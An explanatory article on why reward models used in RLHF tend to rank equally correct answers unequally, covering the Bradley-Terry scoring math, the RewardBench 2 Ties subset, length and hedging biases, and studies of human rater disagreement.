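# Why reward models mishandle prompts with many equally correct answers

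## What should a reward model do when many answers are correct?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which stands in for a human judgment of how good the response is. Developers of language models use these scores to pick the best of several drafts. They also use them as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first ChatGPT and is still a standard part of turning a text predictor into an assistant. Most tests of reward models check whether good responses score above bad ones. When a prompt has many good responses, a reward model can also err by favoring some of them over others. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a reward model that scores "blue" well above "violet" is ranking answers that are equally correct. Training on those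 scores then pushes a language model toward "blue" for no reason that a user would recognize.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers want a learned scorer because, for many requests, nobody can write down a scoring rule. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o. Unlike the question of who the president of the United States is, the question of which poem is better has no factual answer. But people can usually say which they like more, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

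The training data consists of preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The usual format doesn't allow ties, whether a person or a model does the judging. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes how a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt for some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI split every ranking into all its pairs, so nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues trained some of their own reward models on 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had judged.

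The reward model starts out as an ordinary language model. Engineers take off the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number. To connect that number to the labels they need an assumption about how judges choose, and the usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the Bradley-Terry model every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives the form that RLHF papers use:

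P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%.

Training adjusts the reward model until the labels in the data come out as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

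loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

Both formulas use only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. A score of 4.1 for "green" therefore means nothing by itself and is not comparable to a 4.1 on another prompt. OpenAI had to choose a zero point for InstructGPT's reward model, and shifted the scores so that answers written by its contractors averaged zero.

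The gap between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a judge would prefer the higher-scored one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a prompt with two responses where 51% of labelers prefer the first. An accurate reward model would score the first response 0.04 higher. If 90% preferred it, the gap would be 2.2. Scores can reasonably be called nearly equal at a gap of 0.2, where the predicted chance that a judge prefers the higher-scored response is still only 55%.

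### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change. According to Lambert, related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models in this way, with 16 candidate responses per prompt. The procedure selects the top-scoring response whether it leads by 0.01 or by 5.

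RLHF changes the language model. Researchers call the model under training the policy, and write π(y | x) for the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

The first term is the expected reward. E is the average over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the policy produces, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. Maximizing this term alone would push the policy toward whichever responses score highest.

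The second term is the KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, π_ref. The reference model is a fixed earlier version of the policy, usually the version that had just learned to follow instructions from examples. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has drifted from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π

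The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model give every response the same probability, and it grows large when the policy often produces responses that the reference model makes very unlikely. The developer picks a positive weight β, which sets how many points of score are subtracted per unit of divergence. Suppose the reference model, asked to suggest a drink, gives coffee half the time and tea half the time, and the policy has moved to 90% coffee. The divergence is then 0.37. With β at 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used in their main training runs, the penalty for the move is only 0.018 points.

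The KL penalty is there because reward models are imperfect, and a policy under enough pressure to raise its score will end up with responses that score well but read badly. Lambert lists repeated text and sudden switches of language among the symptoms, and reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty to prevent them. Rafailov and colleagues give a second purpose that matters more here, which is to keep the policy's responses varied and stop it from settling on one high-reward answer. The solution of the objective shows that how well the penalty does this depends on the size of β relative to the gaps between scores. The same paper proves that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, so in RLHF, too, only the gaps matter.

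### Prompts with many acceptable answers

An open-answer prompt has more than one fully acceptable answer, and its valid set is all the answers that are equally correct or equally good. Such prompts are common. In the InstructGPT data for the reward model, 46% of customers' prompts asked for free generation, such as stories, and another 11% asked for brainstorming, while under 3% were closed question answering. The kind of valid set can vary widely from prompt to prompt.

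The colors of the rainbow form a closed list of seven. Anyone can write the list down and check an answer against it, and any answer not on it is wrong.

There is no list of correct answers to "Tell me a joke about coffee". Some jokes are a bit weak or only loosely about coffee, so it's unclear exactly which ones count. It can also be unclear whether two responses are different answers, since the same pun in other words is arguably one joke. In a small study in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), people marked pairs of responses as the same or meaningfully different. Their marks matched 99% of the time on prompts with many checkable answers, such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country", but 74% of the time on creative writing.

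"Please suggest a drink", an example from Xiao and colleagues, is a question of taste, so coffee and tea are both fine answers. But people may strongly prefer one, and that preference can be useful to know. For example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. If a reward model scores coffee higher than tea, the gap might reflect what most people like, but it wouldn't be evidence that tea is a wrong answer.

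A reward model should tolerate variety only among valid answers. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, and a user wants to get it every time. Jain and colleagues warn that a method that makes answers more varied without regard to the task could lead a model to misrepresent historical events.

### The ideal pattern of scores

A reward model should give all correct answers nearly the same score and score any incorrect answer clearly lower. Malik and colleagues describe almost the same ideal, which rules out strong or arbitrary preferences among equivalent correct answers, and their benchmark includes a set of prompts that tests for both requirements. The scores below are invented to show this pattern and one way a model can miss it.

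| Answer to "Name a color of the rainbow" | Near-ideal scores | Faulty scores |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Orange | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Yellow | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Green | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Blue | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Indigo | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Violet | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Pink (wrong) | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Brown (wrong) | −0.9 | −0.5 |

Every color of the rainbow beats both wrong answers in both columns, so a test that only compared right answers with wrong ones would give both reward models a perfect score. But the faulty scores separate one correct answer from another far more sharply than they separate a correct answer from a wrong one. In the near-ideal column, the best and worst correct answers, blue and indigo, are 0.3 apart, which corresponds to a judge who picks blue 57% of the time. Indigo leads pink, a wrong answer, by 4.5, which corresponds to picking indigo 99% of the time. In the faulty column, blue leads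 indigo by 3.7 (98%), while indigo leads pink by only 0.7 (67%).

A column like the faulty one can have more than one origin. The labelers may have favored blue, in which case the reward model has accurately learned a bias in the preference data. Or the labels may have been even-handed, and the reward model has gaps between scores that the labels don't support. These problems need different repairs. A policy can also lose variety when nothing is wrong with the scores. Xiao and colleagues argue that the RLHF objective skews the policy even when the reward model represents human preferences exactly. A policy that always answers "blue" therefore doesn't show by itself that the reward model is at fault.

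### When a gap between correct answers is not an error

Equally correct answers can differ in value. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) demonstrates this with a reward model whose score can be followed through the response, using the prompt "What is the capital of Italy?". "Rome" got the highest final score. With "It is Rome", the score dropped on the filler words, then rose sharply when the answer arrived. With "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", it dropped at the start of the addition and partly recovered once the addition was clearly true. Wrong additions, such as "The City of Love", lowered the score.

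All three correct responses name the same city, but it is hard to call the gaps between their scores mistakes, because the right gap depends on who is asking. Someone filling in a quiz wants the one word, while a tourist might prefer the nickname. It is reasonable to ask for a calibrated reward, meaning one whose gaps match real gaps in quality. Equally good answers would then get nearly equal scores, and a clearer or more useful answer would get a somewhat higher one.

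One-word colors nearly meet that condition. "Red" and "green" are both short, clear and true, and it is hard to think of a user who would be better served by one than the other. "Indigo" is more arguable, since some modern lists of the rainbow's colors leave it out, and a labeler who marks it down may doubt that it is correct. Jokes almost never meet the condition. Some coffee jokes are funnier than others, and a reward model should not score them all alike. Closed lists are therefore the cleanest test of whether a reward model ranks equally good answers, even though jokes and drink suggestions are much closer to what people ask a chatbot for.

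## Do reward models score known correct answers equally?

The most direct test is the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, a benchmark Malik and colleagues released in 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In five of them (factuality, instruction following, math, safety and staying on topic), a reward model scores one correct response and three wrong ones, and is counted right if the correct one scores highest. In the sixth, Ties, a prompt can have several correct answers.

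The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 has 102 prompts. The team made them by hand, with some help from AI models, while most of the benchmark's other prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. The team generated candidate answers by varying the system prompt, the standing instruction that a language model reads before the user's message, and then checked the answers by hand. A Ties prompt can have more than 20 candidates, according to a copy of the project's instructions on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms. The overall RewardBench 2 score is a plain average of the six subset scores, so one Ties prompt affects the overall score nearly five times as much as one of the 495 prompts about staying on topic.

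### The scoring rule

The Ties score combines two tests. To pass the accuracy test, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one. To pass the margin test, its correct answers must lead the wrong ones by more than the distance between the best and worst correct answers:

accuracy: lowest correct − highest wrong > 0

margin: lowest correct − highest wrong > highest correct − lowest correct

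The distance on the right of the second line can't be negative, so a reward model that passes the margin test on a prompt also passes the accuracy test. Malik and colleagues call the result a weighted score, but neither their paper nor the benchmark's leaderboard page on Hugging Face gives the weights.

The scores below are invented. The prompt has four correct answers.

| Answer to "Name a month with 30 days" | Model A | Model B |
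|---|---|---|
| June | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| April | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| September | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| November | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| May (wrong) | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| February (wrong) | −0.8 | −2.6 |

Model A passes the accuracy test because its lowest-scoring correct answer, November, scores 0.3 points above its highest-scoring wrong answer, May. But it fails the margin test because its scores for correct answers span 1.9 points, from June at the top to November at the bottom. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these gaps imply that a judge would pick November over May 57% of the time and June over November 87% of the time.

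Model B gives the four correct months the same scores as Model A does, but it passes both tests because it scores its wrong answers lower. The rule compares the sizes of two gaps, so multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change either result. In RLHF, with β unchanged, that multiplication would matter a great deal. A high Ties score therefore means that correctness affects the scores more than other differences between the answers do, but it doesn't guarantee that correct answers get nearly equal scores.

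The rule is also stricter for longer lists of answers. Both tests use only the extreme scores, so one oddly scored answer is enough to fail a prompt, and a prompt with 20 candidates has more chances to contain one than a prompt with six. The Ties score also doesn't show which correct answer scored lowest. If November and indigo consistently score below June and blue, that might be typicality bias, a preference for more typical text at equal quality, but the Ties score would be the same if the order were reversed.

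### How well reward models do

The leading models that Malik and colleagues list score from about 61 to 88 on Ties. The highest score came from a reward model they built on Meta's open Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Ties scores are only loosely related to overall quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a language-model judge, averaged 75.4 over the six subsets but scored 67.2 on Ties, while GPT-4.1 averaged 72.3 and scored 85.4 on Ties.

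Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on the public leaderboard with 84.1 overall, and still led when Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) chose it as one of the models to test in *One Bias After Another*. It scored 81.2 on Ties, compared with about 90 for two LMUnit judges, which rate a response against written criteria, and about 67 for smaller models in the Skywork V2 series.

So the best scorers lose around a tenth of the available credit, and many respectable ones lose a third. It is impossible to tell from the combined score how much of that loss comes from ranking some correct answers above others and how much comes from ranking a wrong answer above a correct one. Small differences between models are also unreliable. With 102 prompts, a model that passes three-quarters of them has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gap between 81 and 90 could be partly luck, though the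 gap between 67 and 90 is much harder to explain that way.

Judges may also have an advantage that has little to do with fairness. The benchmark's code makes them rate each Ties candidate separately on a scale from 1 to 10, because there are too many candidates to compare at once. Malik and colleagues found that judges tend to give several candidates the same rating. This can help on Ties, because a judge that gives all four 30-day months a 10 has a spread of zero, even if a finer scale would have shown that it favors June. It can also hurt, because a judge that also gives a 10 to May, a wrong answer, fails the accuracy test. A reward model with a continuous score almost never produces an exact tie, so it can't benefit from rounding.

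### Size, data and training settings

In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Alex Nikulkov of Meta trained reward models from several sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family, on one dataset of 80,000 preference pairs, holding out a tenth for testing. These are the results for the standard Bradley-Terry versions, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Qwen3 size | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | RewardBench 2 average | Ties |
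|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 83.9% | 22.4 | 5.5 |
| 1.7 | 86.5% | 28.7 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 90.3% | 47.4 | 20.9 |
| 14 | 93.2% | 72.2 | 81.5 |
| 32 | 93.5% | 73.4 | 76.4 |

The smallest model ranks 84% of ordinary pairs correctly but scores close to zero on Ties. Between 8 and 14 billion parameters, accuracy on ordinary pairs rises by 3 points, while the Ties score rises by 61. A developer who tracked only accuracy on ordinary pairs would miss the large gain on Ties.

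But size is not the only factor. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same pairs, scored 69.0, which is 48 points above the Qwen3 model of the same size. Malik and colleagues found smaller gains from size. Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the Ties scores of their Llama-based reward models rose from 76.4 to 88.3, and those of models based on Tulu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's own assistant, rose from 60.6 to 83.1. The averages over all six subsets rose by only 3 or 4 points.

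Malik and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, on two preference datasets, separately and together. It scored 62.4 on Ties with the first dataset, 56.0 with the second, and 87.6 with both, close to the best large model's score. No other small model gained nearly as much from combining the datasets, and Malik and colleagues don't explain why this one did.

Their most informative runs for the question of causes are some of the dullest. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model on the same labels and changed only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, and the number of passes over the data. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the Ties score was 51.7 after one pass, 56.1 after two and 58.2 after three. At 2 × 10⁻⁵ it started at 40.3 and fell to 35.8 and then 31.1. A bias in the labels can't account for a range of 31 to 58, because the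 labels never changed. At least some of the failure on Ties arises in the step from labels to scores. (Some of it may be failure on the accuracy test, since these are combined scores too.)

The training objective also matters. On Llama 3.1 8B, Nikulkov's standard reward model scored 69.0, while a version trained on the same pairs with an objective in the style of Direct Preference Optimization scored 17.5. All this makes the Qwen3 table a bit harder to interpret, because Nikulkov used one learning rate, 10⁻⁵, for every model size, and it may have suited the small models badly.

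### Results since the benchmark came out

Many later papers report RewardBench 2 results without the Ties subset. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits it because its judges pick one best response out of four and so can't choose several winners. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also omits it, and on the other five subsets counts any tie for first place as an error, to avoid rewarding judges that fail to discriminate. That rule is sensible when one response is right and three are wrong, but on "Name a color of the rainbow" it would penalize a judge for rightly scoring correct answers equally. A Stanford lab has published item-by-item results on RewardBench 2 for 1,824 items and 188 test subjects, but its summary has no separate figure for Ties.

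*Auto-Rubric* (2025) does include the Ties subset. It tested Qwen3-32B as a judge, first without and then with explicit rubrics (written criteria for a good response). The rubrics raised the Ties result from 56.86% to 82.35%, the largest gain on any of the six subsets; the next largest was 10 points, on safety. These percentages match 58 and 84 prompts out of 102, which suggests they are simple pass rates rather than the weighted score, so they should not be compared with the leaderboard.

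Judges also often give different verdicts when asked the same question several times. The usual remedy, self-consistency, keeps only the most common verdict. Distribution-calibrated aggregation, a method from December 2025, also uses how the votes were split, so a 7–5 result doesn't count the same as a 12–0 result. This suits ties, where a split vote may be the best sign that neither answer is better.

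Wizwand's *Reward Modeling Evaluation on Reward Bench Ties 2*, a public table of results, lists the method at 90.5% with four votes from a Gemini judge and 91.8% with twelve. Self-consistency scored 84.4% with four votes and 84.2% with twelve, so it did not improve with more votes. These percentages are pairwise accuracy, which is based on comparing two answers at a time. A method can do well on pairs and still fail many prompts under the official rule, because a single bad pair among 20 candidates is enough to fail a prompt.

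### Does the Ties score predict anything?

Malik and colleagues used their best-of-N comparison to check whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice. The comparison covered seven standard tests, including math problems, coding, factual questions and instruction following. The overall benchmark score correlated strongly with the results, at 0.87. The correlation was lower for Ties and for the subset on keeping to the topic. The team attributes this to both subsets involving skills that none of the seven tests directly captures, which doesn't make the subsets less valuable.

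This explanation is convincing for Ties. A grade-school math problem has one right answer, and any draft that reaches it earns full marks. If a reward model scores one correct draft above another for no good reason, the draft it picks is still correct, so the test result doesn't change. The harm would be less variety in a policy's answers after training. The team trained policies with 17 of its reward models, but it judged them on a similar set of skill tests and didn't measure variety. So the lower correlation isn't evidence that unequal scores are harmless, and there is no evidence yet from this benchmark that a better Ties score leads to a more varied policy.

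### The same answer in other words

If a reward model scores "June" above "November", the difference may come from the month itself or from something else about the text. The cleanest way to find out is to keep the answer the same and change how it is phrased.

Fein and colleagues tested this with five reward models, most of them near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each grade-school math problem in a set, they had Llama 3.1 8B write a correct solution and an incorrect one, both around 170 to 180 words long. Then they had it pad the correct solution to about 480 words. Padding doesn't make a solution less correct, so it shouldn't change how often a reward model scores it above the incorrect one. But it changed the results for all five models, in different directions. The oldest, a model built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length and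 much better when the correct one was long, because it rewarded length. Several newer models scored padded solutions lower, sometimes below a short incorrect solution. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think the correction went too far.

Hedging had a larger effect. Fein and colleagues compared answers that began "The answer is" with identical answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When they hedged only the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. It's fine for a reward model to prefer the direct version of a correct answer, and their standard allows for that. They object when the penalty for hedging is so large that a confident wrong answer scores higher. The score gaps between the correct "capital of Italy" answers are a mild form of the same effect.

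They also report that an answer's position affects its score, both in free text and in multiple-choice questions. They reduced the effects of length, hedging and position by finding, for each, a single direction in the reward model's internal activations that tracked the feature, and removing it. This worked less well for another effect they found, in which reward models favor or penalize responses for resembling the style of a particular language model.

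Malik and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern. They collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and compared how reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu ranked them. Each group tended to rank responses from its own base model, or from related models, higher than the other groups did. This preference was slight, but it remained when they separated the reward models by training data. It was stronger for Tulu's responses when the training data included text generated by Tulu.

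## Do reward models agree with people when answers are about equally good?

The Ties prompts come with an answer key. "Write a metaphor about time" has none, so the only way to learn whether two metaphors are equally good is to ask people, and to ask enough of them to tell a real tie from a fluke. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Artificial Hivemind*, a paper better known for reporting that language models give repetitive answers. (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the evidence for that in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*.)

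### 31,250 human judgments

The team took 50 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, it pooled responses from many language models, sorted them into 15 clusters and drew one response from each cluster so that raters would see a variety. Twenty-five people rated each of the 750 responses from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. The team also made ten pairs of responses per prompt, and 25 people judged each pair on a five-step scale with "similar" in the middle, which gave another 12,500 judgments. In all, 2,296 people took part.

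Jiang and colleagues compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language-model judges. The judges were GPT-4o and Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, each with two rubrics. The scores from the 56 language models were based on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is, and more predictable responses scored higher.

The table shows how closely these scores tracked people's ratings. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The two "similar" columns give the correlations for the strictest subsets in the team's main analysis.

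| Scorer | All 750 responses | 598 responses of similar quality | All 500 pairs | 300 most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six reward models, average | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o as judge, overall quality | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 56 language models, average | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

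Reward models agree only weakly with people even on the full sets, before similar answers are selected. On single responses they do slightly worse than plain predictability, and on pairs they do half as well. Jiang and colleagues put more weight on the drop in agreement from the full sets to the subsets of similar answers. They conclude that reward models are poorly calibrated on responses of comparable quality because their training data mostly contains responses that clearly differ.

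The subsets are looser than their name suggests, because the selection methods removed many of the clearest differences but didn't isolate real ties. For single responses, the team used Tukey's fences, a standard rule for discarding outliers. It drops any response whose rating falls outside the middle half of the ratings by more than k times the width of that half. Even at the strictest setting, k = 0.5, the rule kept four-fifths of the responses. For pairs, the team ranked all 500 by how many people had chosen "similar" and kept the top 60% to 95%.

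### Why the correlation would fall anyway

Removing clear differences in quality between answers lowers a correlation, even if the scorer is just as accurate on the answers that remain. Statisticians call this range restriction. In the invented example below, one prompt has four good answers and four poor ones, and the reward model's score is exactly 0.4 away from the human average for every answer.

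| Answer | Human average | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| B | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| C | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| D | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| E | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| F | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| G | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| H | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The correlation is 0.93 across all eight answers but only 0.49 across A to D. The reward model is no less accurate on A to D, but the human averages for those four span 0.6 points instead of 2.6, so the same errors are large relative to the differences between answers.

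The human averages also contain noise. If individual ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of about one point, an average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2, equal to the gap between A and B. Another 25 raters might well reverse the order, and no scorer can reliably predict an order that isn't stable. This test would also fail to credit an ideal reward model that gave A to D identical scores, because its correlation with the human ratings would be undefined.

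The paper's appendix provides some evidence that range restriction explains much of the drop. Jiang and colleagues tried other ways of choosing similar answers, including selecting the 40% of responses whose average human ratings were closest together. When they did this separately for each prompt, the reward models' average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.30. This method leaves a wide range of ratings overall, since the answers to one prompt may cluster around 4.2 and those to another around 3.1. When they selected from all 50 prompts at once, which leaves only answers with nearly the same rating, the correlation fell to 0.10.

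We can't tell from the drop whether reward models have special trouble with equally good answers. The 0.30 correlation may mostly reflect differences between prompts, and reward scores aren't comparable across prompts. The team standardized the scores, but that only helps if it is done separately for each prompt. The judges' correlation also fell under the per-prompt method, from 0.31 to 0.23.

A better test would measure how much reward scores vary among answers that people rate about equally. For each prompt, it would divide the standard deviation of those answers' scores by the gap between their average score and the average score of clearly worse answers. For A to D, this ratio is 0.46 divided by 2.0, or 0.23. An ideal reward model would have a ratio close to zero.

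If another reward model scored A to D at 7.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 4.5, its correlation with people inside the group would still be 0.49, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. But its spread ratio would be 1.15, and it would rank B and C, two good answers, below E, a poor one. The margin test in RewardBench 2 is similar to the spread ratio, but it is stricter and uses only the extreme scores. Jiang and colleagues say that reward models give substantially different scores to equally good responses, but their evidence is correlations rather than spreads. Their ratings are public, so anyone could calculate the spreads.

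### Indifferent or divided

Two answers can have the same average rating for different reasons. Suppose 25 people rate two jokes about coffee. Everyone gives a mild pun a 3. A rude joke about instant coffee gets twelve 1s, one 3 and twelve 5s. Both jokes average 3.0 because an average doesn't show how spread out the ratings are.

The same thing happens with comparisons. If all 25 people have no preference between coffee and tea, the two drinks should get equal scores. If 13 prefer coffee and 12 prefer tea, the Bradley-Terry model again calls for nearly equal scores. But the two cases have different consequences for a policy that always suggests coffee. Where people are indifferent, the only loss is variety. Where they are divided, almost half of them get the drink they like less, every time. A single score per answer can't record which case applies, even if the reward model is perfect. (Averaging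 over groups of annotators with different tastes causes further trouble during training.)

Jiang and colleagues ranked the 750 responses by how much people disagreed about them, using the Shannon entropy of the ratings, which is zero when everyone gives the same rating and highest when the ratings are spread evenly over all five options. The reward models' average correlation with people was 0.29 on the 120 most disputed responses, 0.18 on the top 60 and −0.07 on the top 30. A correlation over 30 items has a standard error of almost 0.2, so the last figure is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. Range restriction applies here too, since a response with equal numbers of every rating must average exactly 3.

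The result also depends on how one defines disagreement. Entropy doesn't measure how far apart ratings are, so twelve 3s and thirteen 4s count as the same amount of disagreement as twelve 1s and thirteen 5s. The team also tried ranking responses by the share of raters who didn't give the most common rating. On the 30 most disputed responses by that measure, the reward models' correlation was 0.38, higher than on the full set. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its findings as consistent across methods.

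For pairs, the formula mixes indifference with division outright:

disagreement = 1 − (larger camp + ½ × "similar" votes) / all votes

If all 25 people vote "similar", the formula gives 0.5, the highest possible value. A 13–12 split gives 0.48. So the formula rates a pair that everyone called similar as slightly more disputed than a pair that split people almost evenly.

### What reward models do with a split vote

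Zhang, Wang and colleagues had separated the two cases a year earlier in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). They obtained the individual votes behind two preference datasets previously released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. After setting aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found annotators disagreed about the winner on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

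Little of this disagreement came from carelessness. In a hand-checked sample, differences in length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response had 356 words and the other had 53, and people could reasonably prefer either.

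The reward-model column below shows the average gap between the scores a reward model gave the two responses. That model was trained on HelpSteer2 to predict ratings on a 1-to-5 scale. The other columns show how often a language-model judge picked a winner instead of calling a tie.

| How people voted | Reward-model score gap | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
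| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 | 73% | 65% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 | 43% | 52% |
| Divided | 1.22 | 74% | 57% |
| Strongly divided | 1.34 | 76% | 65% |

Both the reward model and the judge reflected people's indifference between answers, at least partly. When most people saw a tie, the reward model's score gap between the two answers was about half as large as when people agreed on a winner, and the judge named a winner less often. Strong disagreement among people had much less effect. The judge named a winner at least as often as when people agreed, and the reward model's gap was closer to its size on pairs where people agreed than to its size on ties.

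The score gaps on ties are still not small. Scores from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a leading reward model at the time, implied on average a 76% chance that people would prefer the higher-scored response when most of them had called a tie, compared with 84% when they agreed on a winner. Part of the 76% is unavoidable, because the measure always takes the higher-scored response and so can't go below 50%. In Zhang and colleagues' own MultiPref reward model, training on every individual vote instead of the majority label lowered the figure for ties from 66% to 58%, but it also lowered the figure for pairs where people agreed, from 79% to 67%.

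They then tested whether a small score gap could serve as a warning that people are divided. They measured how often a strongly divided pair had a smaller gap than a pair people agreed on, which would be 50% by chance. The rate was 49% for Skywork and 40% for Nemotron, so Nemotron's gap was usually larger on the divided pair. Using all the votes in training didn't help.

The judges also favored some reasonable ways of handling an ambiguous prompt over others. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, while those that asked the user for clarification averaged 6.9, though either can be a good answer.

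Later work has mostly tried to predict the whole range of opinion instead of one number. Zhang and colleagues built such reward models, and the best ones identified the divided pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. That is a real improvement, but not enough for a developer to rely on heavily. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judges to match the distribution of human votes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its predicted distributions more often have several peaks when people's ratings of a response are more divided, which a single score cannot show. However, *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that a system can take account of many views and still train toward one selected answer.

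A lack of suitable data limits research on this question. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. In only 27.6% of pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The paper also notes that few datasets keep each annotator's label. In PRISM, only one person rates each conversation, so the dataset can't be used to measure disagreement between raters.

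### Creative writing when correctness is equal

Creative-writing benchmarks test for a different weakness, which is failing to identify the response people prefer when neither has a factual or grammatical error. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most direct test of this, WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs covering fiction, poetry, humor, advertising and other genres. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and trained annotators scored them from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative). The benchmark includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response and the scores differed by at least one point.

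On average, four standard reward models picked the answer people preferred 52.7% of the time, and fourteen language-model judges did so 53.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mostly teaches reward models to detect errors rather than recognize good writing. "Generative" reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose, scored 81.8%.

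The results are less stark than that, because the 81.8% is one generative model's score in English. The three generative models average about 65% over both languages, and the weakest gets 50.3% in Chinese. One of the four standard reward models, RM-Mistral-7B, got 62.6% of the English pairs right, nearly nine standard errors above guessing. Another, AceMath-7B, was built to grade mathematics. Its English results match those of Skywork's 27B model exactly in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error and makes the 52.7% average a bit suspect.

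The paper also emphasizes large swings between genres, such as 18.2% for AceMath on Chinese poetry and 81.8% for Skywork's 27B model. Those percentages match 2 and 9 correct out of 11, so they may be based on only 11 poems. The benchmark is also supposed to match responses for length, but the lengths of the winning English responses vary about three times as much as those of the losing ones, so length could still be a clue to which response won.

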